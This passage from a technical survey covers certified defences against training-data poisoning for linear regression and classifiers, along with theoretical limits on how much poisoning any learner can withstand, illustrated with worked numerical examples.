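Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, and two labels may be wrong by up to 2 each. The largest possible shift is 2 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.6. The limit is exact, because raising the first two labels by 2 reaches it. If three labels may be wrong, the limit is 2.0, reached by also lowering the third label by 2, because its weight is negative.

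Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, prove that sorting the weights in this way still gives the exact range when each label has its own limits or when only some labels are suspect. For example, an employer may believe that past salaries were sometimes too low but never too high. With the four weights above, raising at most two labels by at most 2 each can increase the prediction by 1.6 but lower it by only 0.4, because only the third weight is negative.

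They applied the method to a model that predicts people's incomes. If 1% of the training incomes may be wrong by up to $4,000, 91.2% of the predictions cannot move by more than $2,000. If the errors can reach $10,000, the share falls to 69.6%, and if 2% of the incomes may be wrong by that much, it falls to 3.6%. For a given percentage of wrong incomes, only the ratio of the maximum error to the tolerated change in a prediction matters, so errors of up to $20,000 with a tolerance of $4,000 would also give 69.6% and 3.6%.

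The method also works for a classifier that uses the sign of the least-squares score. The table gives the percentage of test predictions that no set of label flips can change, for different shares of training labels flipped.

| Task | Accuracy | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage approvals | 61.9 | 93.9 | 79.4 | 61.3 | 33.7 | 5.2 |
| Income above $50,000 | 76.5 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 4.8 |
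| MNIST-1-7 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 93.1 | 84.4 | 60.8 | 23.3 |

Because the method is exact, it leaves none of the other predictions undecided. With 1% of the labels in doubt, 49.3% of the income predictions would each change under some choice of flips. Antidote-P, the decision-tree program by the same three researchers, left most such cases undecided.

On MNIST-1-7, 88.3% of the predictions withstand flips in 0.75% of the labels (roughly 100). An ordinary least-squares classifier with an exact proof therefore does about as well as Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues' smoothed classifier (89.2%), which also used features from a neural network. Meyer and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty on large weights makes more predictions robust but lowers accuracy. As with the earlier certificates for linear classifiers, the defender must choose the penalty without using the suspect labels.

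### Deleting rows to reverse a conclusion

Economists often run a regression to estimate a single coefficient, such as the effect of a loan programme on household income, and the study's conclusion may depend on its sign. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) defines a regression's stability as the smallest number of rows whose deletion reverses the sign. As with Antidote's proofs for trees, a lower bound on stability also covers inserted rows. If the stability is at least 29, deleting any 28 rows leaves the sign unchanged, so inserting 28 or fewer rows cannot have reversed it.

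Trying every deletion is impossible, since a dataset of 3,895 rows has about 10⁷¹ subsets of 28 rows. In 2020 Broderick, Giordano and Meager proposed a fast search that gives each row an influence score, an estimate of how far the coefficient would fall without that row, and deletes the highest-scoring rows first.

A regression with one feature and no offset shows how the estimate can fail. Its slope is w = Σxy / Σx², and its error on row i is rᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ. Deleting a set T of rows lowers the slope by exactly

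Σ_T xᵢrᵢ / (Σx² − Σ_T xᵢ²),

where Σ_T adds up only the deleted rows. The influence score of row i is xᵢrᵢ / Σx², which ignores the reduction in the denominator. The estimate is accurate only if the deleted rows contribute little to Σx².

Suppose ten rows have x = 1 and y = 24, ten have x = 1 and y = −25, and one has x = 20 and y = 11. The slope without an intercept is 210/420 = 0.5. The distant row has an influence score of 0.048, which suggests that deleting it would lower the slope to about 0.45, but the slope falls to −0.5. Each of the ten rows with y = 24 has a higher score, 0.056. A search that deletes rows in order of these initial scores must delete nine of them to change the slope's sign, although deleting the distant row alone would be enough.

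Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma refined the search by recalculating the scores after every deletion. With the scores used here, that would find a set of two, still one more than the minimum. The size of the set found is an upper bound on the stability, but the search cannot rule out a smaller set.

Some published studies have overestimated how much data must be removed to change their results. A study of incarceration in the American South used influence scores and reported that at least 19% of the data would have to be removed to change the outcome, but Freund and Hopkins found that removing less than 6% is enough. Another study, of whether autocracies exaggerate their economic growth, reported a minimum of 5%, but Freund and Hopkins found a set of about 3%.

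### Lower bounds and the number of features

Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, obtain lower bounds on stability, the smallest number of rows whose deletion reverses a coefficient's sign. They do this by allowing the attacker to delete fractions of rows. If deleting some rows reverses the sign, then gradually reducing their weights makes the coefficient reach zero before the rows are fully deleted. The smallest fractional deletion that makes the coefficient zero is therefore never larger than the stability.

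If the other coefficients were known, the error on every row would be known too, and a linear program could find the smallest fractional deletion. Since they are unknown, the method divides their possible values into regions. Within a region, each row's error lies between two limits, which a linear program uses to compute a lower bound on the deletions needed. The lowest of these bounds is a lower bound for the whole problem.

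The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is practical only for two or three features. According to Freund and Hopkins, Moitra and Rohatgi proved, under standard assumptions about computation, that any algorithm that always finds the exact answer also needs exponentially more time as features are added, at least n raised to a power proportional to the number of features, where n is the number of rows.

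Freund and Hopkins instead used a commercial solver, treating both the coefficients and the row weights as unknowns. The solver repeatedly splits the range of possible values and bounds the best solution in each part. On two-feature problems from a dataset of Boston house prices, its upper and lower bounds were within 1% of each other in 94% of cases, compared with 8% for the regional method. With more features, the solver often found small damaging sets but rarely proved a useful lower bound.

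A regression with a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether a person was offered a loan, is much easier. Its slope is the mean outcome of the treated people minus that of the untreated. The best deletions for reversing a positive slope are always the highest outcomes among the treated and the lowest among the untreated, so the only thing left to search for is how many to delete from each group.

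For example, suppose the treated outcomes are 5, 6 and 10 and the untreated ones are 2, 6 and 7, with means of 7 and 5. Deleting the 10 leaves means of 5.5 and 5, and deleting the 2 leaves 7 and 6.5, so one deletion is not enough. Deleting both leaves 5.5 and 6.5, which reverses the order of the means, so the stability is exactly two. Freund and Hopkins computed the exact stability of seven microcredit trials this way. In several of them, the influence scores had missed the smallest set.

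They also generated 1,000 rows with four features and a strong linear trend, for which none of these methods could prove a useful lower bound. Another method, based on eigenvalues, proved that reversing the coefficient's sign would require deleting at least 10% of the rows. The idea is that a small share of the rows can move the coefficient far only if the data are very unevenly spread, and the eigenvalues give a bound on how uneven they are in any direction. This method did not improve the bounds on any of their real datasets.

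### Bounding what the influence scores leave out

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, keep the influence scores and prove a limit on their error. With one feature, deleting rows shifts the slope by exactly the sum of their scores divided by 1 minus their share of Σx². If no k rows together hold more than 2% of Σx², deleting k rows can move the slope by at most 1/0.98, or about 1.02, times the sum of the k highest scores. In the example with 21 rows, the distant row holds 95% of Σx², so deleting it shifts the slope by 21 times its score.

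With several features, their algorithm, ACRE, splits the shift of the coefficient into the sum of the influence scores and a correction. The size of the correction is at most

M₁ · M₂ / (1 − M₃),

provided M₃ is below 1. Each M is an upper limit on the length of a sum of k vectors, one per deleted row. M₃ limits how much of the features' overall variation the deleted rows can hold, like the share of Σx² above. The vectors for M₁ are the rows' features multiplied by their errors, and those for M₂ are the features multiplied by their component in the direction of the coefficient.

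Finding the k vectors with the longest sum is hard, but an upper limit is easy to compute. The squared length of a sum of k vectors is the sum of all k² dot products between them, including each vector's product with itself. For each row, ACRE adds up its k largest dot products with the rows, including itself, then adds up the k largest of these totals. This gives an upper limit on the squared length, which may exceed the true maximum because it can combine dot products that no single set of k rows could produce. The running time grows with the square of the number of rows and in proportion to the number of features.

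Columns that mark categories can restrict how many deletions ACRE can certify against. The study of economic growth has a column for each country, and Montenegro has only eight rows. Deleting all eight leaves its column empty, so M₃ reaches 1 and the limit becomes infinite. ACRE could therefore certify the sign against at most seven deletions.

A second algorithm, OHARE, subtracts each country's averages from its rows. Ordinary regression on the adjusted rows then gives the same coefficient without needing the country columns. Deleting rows also changes the averages, so OHARE bounds that effect for every possible number of deletions in each country, then finds the worst way to divide k deletions among the countries.

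The table shows some of the results. The lower bound is the number of deletions that OHARE proves necessary, and the last column gives the smallest set that the influence searches found.

| Regression | Rows | Features | Lower bound | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and night-time light | 3,895 | 209 | 29 | 110 |
| Mexican cash transfers, ineligible households, first period | 4,543 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
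| Mexican cash transfers, eligible households, third period | 10,368 | 18 | 178 | 555 |
| Oregon health insurance, health not poor | 23,361 | 18 | 40 | 149 |
| Oregon health insurance, depression screening | 23,147 | 18 | 32 | 116 |

The second row's answer is exact, and it is alarming because the sign depends on just five of 4,543 households. In the other rows, the true stability could be up to about four times the lower bound. Still, earlier methods gave no useful bound for any of these studies. OHARE took 25 seconds for the growth regression and about nine minutes for the Oregon ones.

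Before running the audit, Rubinstein and Hopkins discarded 921 records with unclear entries from the Mexican data. They also log-transformed the amount of land each household owned, because about 50 households accounted for more than 80% of the variation in land. The bounds therefore apply to this adjusted regression, and keeping the original land column would weaken the guarantee.

Like Antidote's proofs, the audits do not protect against altered labels or withheld rows. A linear model's prediction is a combination of its coefficients, so the calculation used for coefficients can also bound the number of deletions needed to push a prediction past a threshold. Rubinstein and Hopkins leave logistic regression and LASSO to future work.

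### The median as a vote

For learners without such formulas, Hammoudeh and Lowd turn regression into voting. They train several models and predict the median of their outputs. To certify that the prediction stays at or below a limit, they count each output at or below the limit as a vote in favour and the rest as votes against. With an odd number of models, the median stays within the limit as long as most votes are in favour.

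Suppose seven models price a house at 190, 200, 205, 210, 215, 240 and 260 thousand dollars, so the median is 210. Five models predict at most 230 and two predict more, which amounts to a five-to-two vote that the median is at or below 230. Corrupting one model can reduce this to four to three, and corrupting a second can reverse the majority, so the upper bound holds against one corrupted model. The vote that the median is at or above 195 is six to one, so the lower bound holds against two. The median is therefore certified to stay between 195 and 230 if at most one model is corrupted.

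If each model trains on its own part of the data, as in a partition ensemble, one insertion or deletion corrupts at most one model. The certified radius for the range is then 1 in symmetric difference. Hammoudeh and Lowd also use the median of the labels of the k nearest neighbours and the median of all the labels within a fixed region. In the nearest-neighbour case, one changed training example replaces at most one label. If the seven prices were the labels in a fixed region, the limit of 230 would hold against two insertions or deletions, because each shifts the balance of votes by only one.

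They also tighten the proof for ensembles by finding how many changes each model can withstand, an idea that EnsembleCert later applied to label flips. Suppose five models predict a price of 230 or less, and pushing them above 230 would take 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 changes to their respective training data. The attacker has to push two of them over the limit, which takes at least 2 + 3 = 5 changes, so the limit holds against any four changes.

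Hammoudeh and Lowd guarantee the accuracy of up to 50% of test predictions when 1% of the training set is corrupted, and up to 30% when 4% is corrupted. These are the best figures across their regression and classification datasets. For regression, they also depend on how much error the user allows in a prediction. Unlike the bound for TRIM, these certificates apply to individual predictions, and they work with any learner.

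### Enclosing every reachable model

The methods above do a separate calculation for each prediction or coefficient. A defender with many test inputs can instead compute a set containing every model that any allowed training set could produce, then check each input against that set.

In least squares, each coefficient is a weighted sum of the labels. Meyer and colleagues sort the weights for each coefficient to find the exact lowest and highest values that wrong labels could give it. Together, these ranges form a box that contains every model that wrong labels could produce. Checking 10,000 income predictions took 31 seconds with the box and 384 seconds with the exact method.

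The box can be much too large because it ignores how the coefficients change together. Suppose the only possible label error raises one coefficient by up to 0.4 and lowers another by the same amount. If an input has the value 1 for both features, the two changes cancel and its prediction stays the same. But the box also contains models in which only the first coefficient rises, so it allows the prediction to increase by up to 0.4. On MNIST-1-7, with 1% of the labels in doubt and a penalty that slightly reduced accuracy, the box method still certified about 90% of the predictions as robust. With 2% in doubt, on some of the data, it certified none, although the exact method certified 80%.

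Many learners have no formula for their parameters and find them by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) keep a lower and an upper limit for each parameter throughout training. At each step, they bound the gradient over all parameters within these limits and all allowed changes to the training examples, then update the limits to include every value the parameters could take.

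The method is worked out in detail for neural networks, but it also covers linear and logistic regression because a linear model is a single-layer network. Certifying a logistic regression prediction is simple once training ends. For each feature of the input, the defender picks whichever limit on the weight gives the lower score. If the total, including the lowest possible offset, is still positive, no allowed training set can make the prediction negative.

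The limits can widen quickly, even for a simple learner. Suppose a model has one parameter w and trains on two examples, each with the feature 1, whose labels average 2. It uses the loss ½(w − y)² and a step size of 0.5. The attacker can change one label by up to 0.4, so the average lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Each step replaces w with w − 0.5 × (w − the average label). Starting from zero, w approaches the average label, so its possible values never span more than 0.4.

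The interval method computes the lower limit by taking the lowest possible w and subtracting half of the highest possible gradient. But the gradient is highest when w is highest, so this combines two values of w that cannot occur together. As a result, each step multiplies the width of the enclosure by 1.5 and adds 0.2. The width is 0.2 after one step, 0.5 after two and about 23 after ten. The enclosure is sound but too wide to be useful, while the least-squares formula gives the exact range immediately.

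Zhu and others (2024) compute a better enclosure for linear regression by tracking these connections with zonotopes, shapes that represent how several quantities depend on the same uncertain values. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the step-by-step method to tighter shapes and to mixed-integer programs, which give smaller enclosures than plain intervals but take more computation.

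The 2024 method can analyse an unmodified learner if the attacker may alter up to n examples by limited amounts. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, a single one could produce a gradient of any size, so the learner has to clip each example's gradient to a fixed limit, and the proof applies only to this clipped learner. With gradients clipped to between −1 and 1 and batches of 100 examples, replacing one example moves the average gradient by at most 0.02 per parameter. The method also selects the n most harmful examples separately for each parameter and allows all n to appear in every batch, which makes the enclosure larger than any real attack could require.

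## How much poisoning any learner can withstand

A defence may certify only a few changes because its proof is loose or because no learner could do better on the task. To distinguish these cases, learning theorists work out how well the best possible learner could do against a given poisoning budget, with no limit on computing time.

### Two worlds that look the same

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) studies a model that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. Each time the learner draws a training example, there is a probability η that an attacker can replace it. The attacker knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state.

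Suppose 5% of a company's email comes from one new sender, and either all of that sender's messages are spam or none are. The attacker makes every replacement a message from this sender with the wrong label. If η is 1/21, or about 4.8%, the sender's genuine messages make up 20/21 × 5% = 1/21 of the training set, the same share as the fakes. Half of the sender's messages are then labelled spam in either case, so more data would not help. The learner has to guess, and in at least one of the two cases it has at least an even chance of misclassifying 5% of all email.

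The same argument works for any class of rules in which two rules agree on one input and disagree on another. As *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* puts it, no learner can reach accuracy ε when

η ≥ ε/(1 + ε),

whatever the size of the training set. Turned round, an attacker who controls a share η of the data can force an error of η/(1 − η), or 3.1% when η is 3%. The same figure limits the damage to a learner that directly minimises its training mistakes, as Koh and colleagues noted, so the limit is close to attainable in principle. In practice it can be expensive, since a learner that tolerates noise within Δ of the limit needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² examples. With ε = 10% the limit is 9.1%, so tolerating 8.1% takes on the order of 1,000 examples and tolerating 9.0% takes 100,000.

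Random errors are far less harmful than deliberate ones. Many efficient learners can reach any desired accuracy when labels flip at random at any rate below one half, according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025).

### An attacker who knows the test input

Kearns and Li's attacker tries to raise the learner's overall error. Gao and colleagues consider an attacker who sees the training set and the test input, then replaces up to b of the m training examples. They prove that if b grows more slowly than m, any class that is learnable from clean data stays learnable, with certificates. Their learner is a partition ensemble with about √(b·m) parts, ignoring constant factors. With m = 1,000,000 and b = 100, the ensemble has 10,000 parts of 100 examples each, and the attacker can alter at most 1% of the parts.

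The result fails if the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, however small. Gao and colleagues place positive examples around one circle and negative examples around another directly below it, so that a horizontal plane separates them. To change the prediction at a point on the upper circle, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the diagonally opposite arc of the lower circle. A tilted plane now fits every label. The data look exactly like clean data labelled by the tilted plane, so a learner that would predict correctly if that plane were the true one must misclassify the chosen point when the horizontal plane is. The attacker can do this for any point, and with enough training data the error under attack approaches 100%.

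With many features, an attacker needs only a small share of the training data, even if the data are well behaved. For linear classifiers without an offset and inputs spread evenly over a sphere in p dimensions, Gao and colleagues prove that the critical share is on the order of 1/√p. Most points on such a sphere lie at an angle of about 1/√p from any given plane through its centre, so a slight tilt can move the boundary past them. With 10,000 features, the critical share is around 1%, ignoring constant factors.

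### The best possible error

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) works out the lowest error a learner can guarantee when the attacker replaces a share η of the examples. This error depends on the VC dimension d of the class of rules, the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of labels. For straight lines in a plane, d is 3, because a line can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points can be split in all sixteen. For linear classifiers with p features and an offset, d is p + 1.

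If some rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the best possible error against a targeted attack is proportional to ηd. For example, suppose a class can label d inputs in any way, and all but one of them are rare, each with probability η/2. A rare input appears about ηn/2 times among n examples, so the attacker can usually relabel every copy of the one under test. The other inputs reveal nothing about its label, so the learner can only guess, and this applies to rare inputs with a total probability of about ηd/2. An attacker who did not know the test input could relabel all copies of only about two rare inputs, causing an error of about η.

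For example, suppose a training set has 100,000 examples with ten features each, the class is linear classifiers with an offset, and the attacker can replace 100 examples. Then η is 0.1%, d is 11 and ηd is 1.1%. This figure leaves out constants that matter a great deal, because the proofs guarantee only that the best learner's worst-case error lies between ηd/32 and 42ηd, or between 0.03% and 46%.

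The upper figure comes from a partition ensemble of 700 parts with about 143 examples each. The attacker can poison at most a seventh of the parts, so the vote is still right if fewer than a sixth of the clean models are wrong about an input. The chance that a sixth or more are wrong is at most six times a single model's average error. For the best learner, that error is at most 11/144, or 7.6%, which gives a bound of 46%. Since the attacker needs 350 wrong votes, a more careful count with the same numbers lowers this to about 21%.

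This guarantee is compatible with the two circles result, where the error approaches 100%, because that attack applies to learners whose error on clean data keeps falling as the data grow. Such a learner must eventually fit exceptions as small as the flipped arcs, and the attacker can fake exceptions of that size. Each part of the partition ensemble stays at 143 examples however much data arrives, so the ensemble never learns such small exceptions, real or fake. This limits the damage from poisoning but reduces accuracy on clean data somewhat. Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in experiments, where the more accurate learners tended to be more vulnerable to targeted attacks.

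A defender who wants one linear classifier instead of a vote can train an SVM on each part and combine them into a single plane that agrees with the vote wherever the majority is large enough. The bound on the error then grows with ηd³, so it is useless in this example, where 0.001 × 11³ is more than 1. Hanneke and colleagues do not know whether the cubic dependence on d is necessary.

### When no rule fits the data

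Real data seldom fit any rule perfectly. Hanneke and colleagues prove that in this case, for any deterministic learner, there is some distribution on which an attacker can force the learner's error to at least twice that of the best rule.

Suppose 10,000 training examples have identical features, and a fair coin toss decides each label. Without poisoning, the best rule is wrong half the time. The number of positive labels is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who can flip 2% of the labels, or 200, can almost always decide which label has the majority. If the attacker has seen the test label, they can give the opposite label the majority, and a learner that predicts the majority label will be wrong almost every time.

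Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, show that a randomised learner can avoid this. In the coin example, the learner could draw 50 of the 10,000 examples at random and follow their majority. On average, only one of the 50 has a flipped label, and one label seldom decides the vote, so the attack raises the error from 50% to about 61% rather than to nearly 100%. In general, Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the best possible error is the best rule's error plus an excess on the order of √(ηd), ignoring logarithmic factors. More data does not remove this excess, because for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which the attacker can force it at infinitely many training set sizes.

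Their learner for general classes picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's training error rate rises. Changing a few examples therefore barely changes these probabilities. Researchers in differential privacy use the same technique.

The learner does not have to keep its random numbers secret. In the coin example, it can draw a number r between 0 and 1 and predict positive if r is below the share of possible samples of 50 with a positive majority. The attacker can move that share only between about 39% and 61%, so seeing r helps the attacker only if r falls in this range. A deterministic learner always switches its prediction at the same threshold, and the worst distribution lies at that threshold. The proof assumes that the distribution is fixed before the learner draws r.

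The table gives the rates without constants for η = 0.1% and d = 11.

| Attacker | Clean data | Best possible error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the test input | Some rule fits perfectly | η | 0.1% |
| Knows the test input | Some rule fits perfectly | ηd | 1.1% |
| Knows the test input | No rule fits perfectly | Best rule's error + √(ηd) | Best rule's error + 10.5 points |

The constants are even looser in the last row, where the proven upper limit on the excess is 36√(ηd) · ln(e/(ηd)). This limit exceeds 100% unless ηd is below about four in a million. The rates therefore show how the damage grows with the budget and the richness of the class, but they can't be used to predict the error of a particular model.

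### The lethal dose conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict an input correctly, no learner trained on N examples can withstand more than on the order of N/n insertions and deletions. If that learner needs 60 clean digits to recognise an image, a training set of 60,000 could tolerate at most on the order of 1,000 changes. The intuition is that when N/n examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains about one of them.

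The rate of Hanneke and colleagues has the same form. Reaching an error of ε on clean data takes about n = d/ε examples, and keeping ηd below ε limits the attacker to εN/d = N/n changes. But the conjecture concerns one input at a time, so the limit can be higher for a clear 1 than for an ambiguous 8.

The Lethal Dose Conjecture cannot hold for every learner, because one that always answers "spam" needs no data and poisoning cannot affect it. Wang, Levine and Feizi therefore consider only learners that depend on the data in a reasonable way. For instance, swapping two labels throughout the training set must swap the same two labels in the learner's predictions. They analyse three tasks under such restrictions.

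| Task | Clean examples needed, at least on the order of | Share of poison that defeats every allowed learner, on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| Match k distinct groups of inputs to k labels | k | 1/k |
| Memorise m unrelated inputs | m | 1/m |
| Tell apart k classes with Gaussian features | k/Δ | Δ/k |

Here Δ is small when the input is almost as close to another class's centre as to its own. These results are about tasks, so they do not establish the conjecture for SVMs, trees or nearest neighbours on real data.

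The Gaussian result is also weaker than it looks, because k/Δ is only a lower bound on n. If n is larger, N/n is smaller than the size of the proven attack. A biased coin shows that this gap can be real. Suppose 51% of labels are positive. A majority vote needs about 4,100 examples to be right 90% of the time, so with a million examples N/n is about 240. But the full million contains about 20,000 more positive labels than negative ones, so an attacker must flip about 10,000 to overturn the majority. With 50.5% positive labels, N/n would fall to a quarter while the number of flips would only halve, so no constant factor can close the gap. The conjecture seems to need an exception for tasks with very noisy labels.

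Where the conjecture holds, partition ensembles are within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A defender who gives each model n examples gets N/n models, and the certified radius is half the vote gap. If 1,000 models vote 800 to 200, the radius is about 300, while the conjectured limit is on the order of 1,000. A more data-efficient learner can use smaller parts and so achieve a larger radius.

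Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this idea on the nearest-neighbour classifiers of Jia and colleagues, which had withstood far more poison than a partition ensemble of neural networks. If the conjecture is right, nearest neighbours must be learning from less data. Wang and colleagues built a partition ensemble from fixed-radius nearest-neighbour models, using the same edge features as Jia and colleagues, and let a model abstain when it had no neighbours. This made the ensemble about as robust as the original nearest-neighbour classifiers.

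The conjecture implies little about availability attacks. Each test input may need different poison, as Suya and others point out in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, and an attacker with one budget may be unable to supply all of it. The paper identifies distributions that resist attack.

### From average rates to single predictions

Hanneke and colleagues and Chornomaz and colleagues give rates averaged over random training sets and test inputs, on the worst distribution for the learner. A certificate applies to one training set and one input, and needs no assumption about the distribution. A certified result can therefore be far better than the theoretical rate without contradicting it. For example, Levine and Feizi's ensemble of one-label models on MNIST-1-7 withstood flips in nearly half the labels, a share at which all the worst-case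 rates are useless. The two digits form clean clusters, and the attacker could not insert images, so there were no rare inputs whose correct labels the attacker could outnumber with false ones.

Hanneke and colleagues connect the two kinds of result with an inequality. The error under attack is at most the error on clean data plus the share of predictions that an attack can change. If a learner trained on clean data misclassifies 3% of inputs and 90% of its predictions are certified, its error under any attack within the budget is at most 13%. The bound does not guarantee that any particular certified prediction is right.

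In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022), Balcan, Blum, Hanneke and Sharma certify that a prediction is correct, not only that it is stable. This requires an assumption about the true labels, for example that some rule in a known class labels every genuine example correctly. If at most b training examples are fake or mislabelled, that rule makes at most b mistakes on the training set. So if every rule in the class with at most b mistakes gives an input the same label, that label is correct.

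Suppose the true rule is "positive above some threshold", and the training set has 100 negative examples spread evenly from 0 to 4 and 100 positive ones spread evenly from 6 to 10. Any such rule that labels an input of 8 negative misclassifies the 50 positive examples between 6 and 8. The true label at 8 must therefore be positive if fewer than 50 examples are fake or mislabelled. This holds even if genuine examples have been removed, because removing them never adds to the true rule's mistakes.

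An input of 5.5 has no such guarantee even without poison, because thresholds of 5 and 5.8 both fit the data and give it different labels. Its nine nearest neighbours are all positive, so a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 9 can still certify its prediction against four modifications. This certifies only that the prediction is stable, since the data don't determine whether it is correct.

For linear classifiers, the number to compare with b is Gupta and colleagues' robustness r, the fewest mistakes made by any linear classifier that gives the input the other label. If some linear rule labels every genuine record correctly, and fewer than r examples are fake or mislabelled, the prediction is correct. Their lower bounds on r could therefore prove predictions correct, but those bounds were often zero. A defender would also have to know that such a rule exists, which is implausible for data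 about people's incomes.
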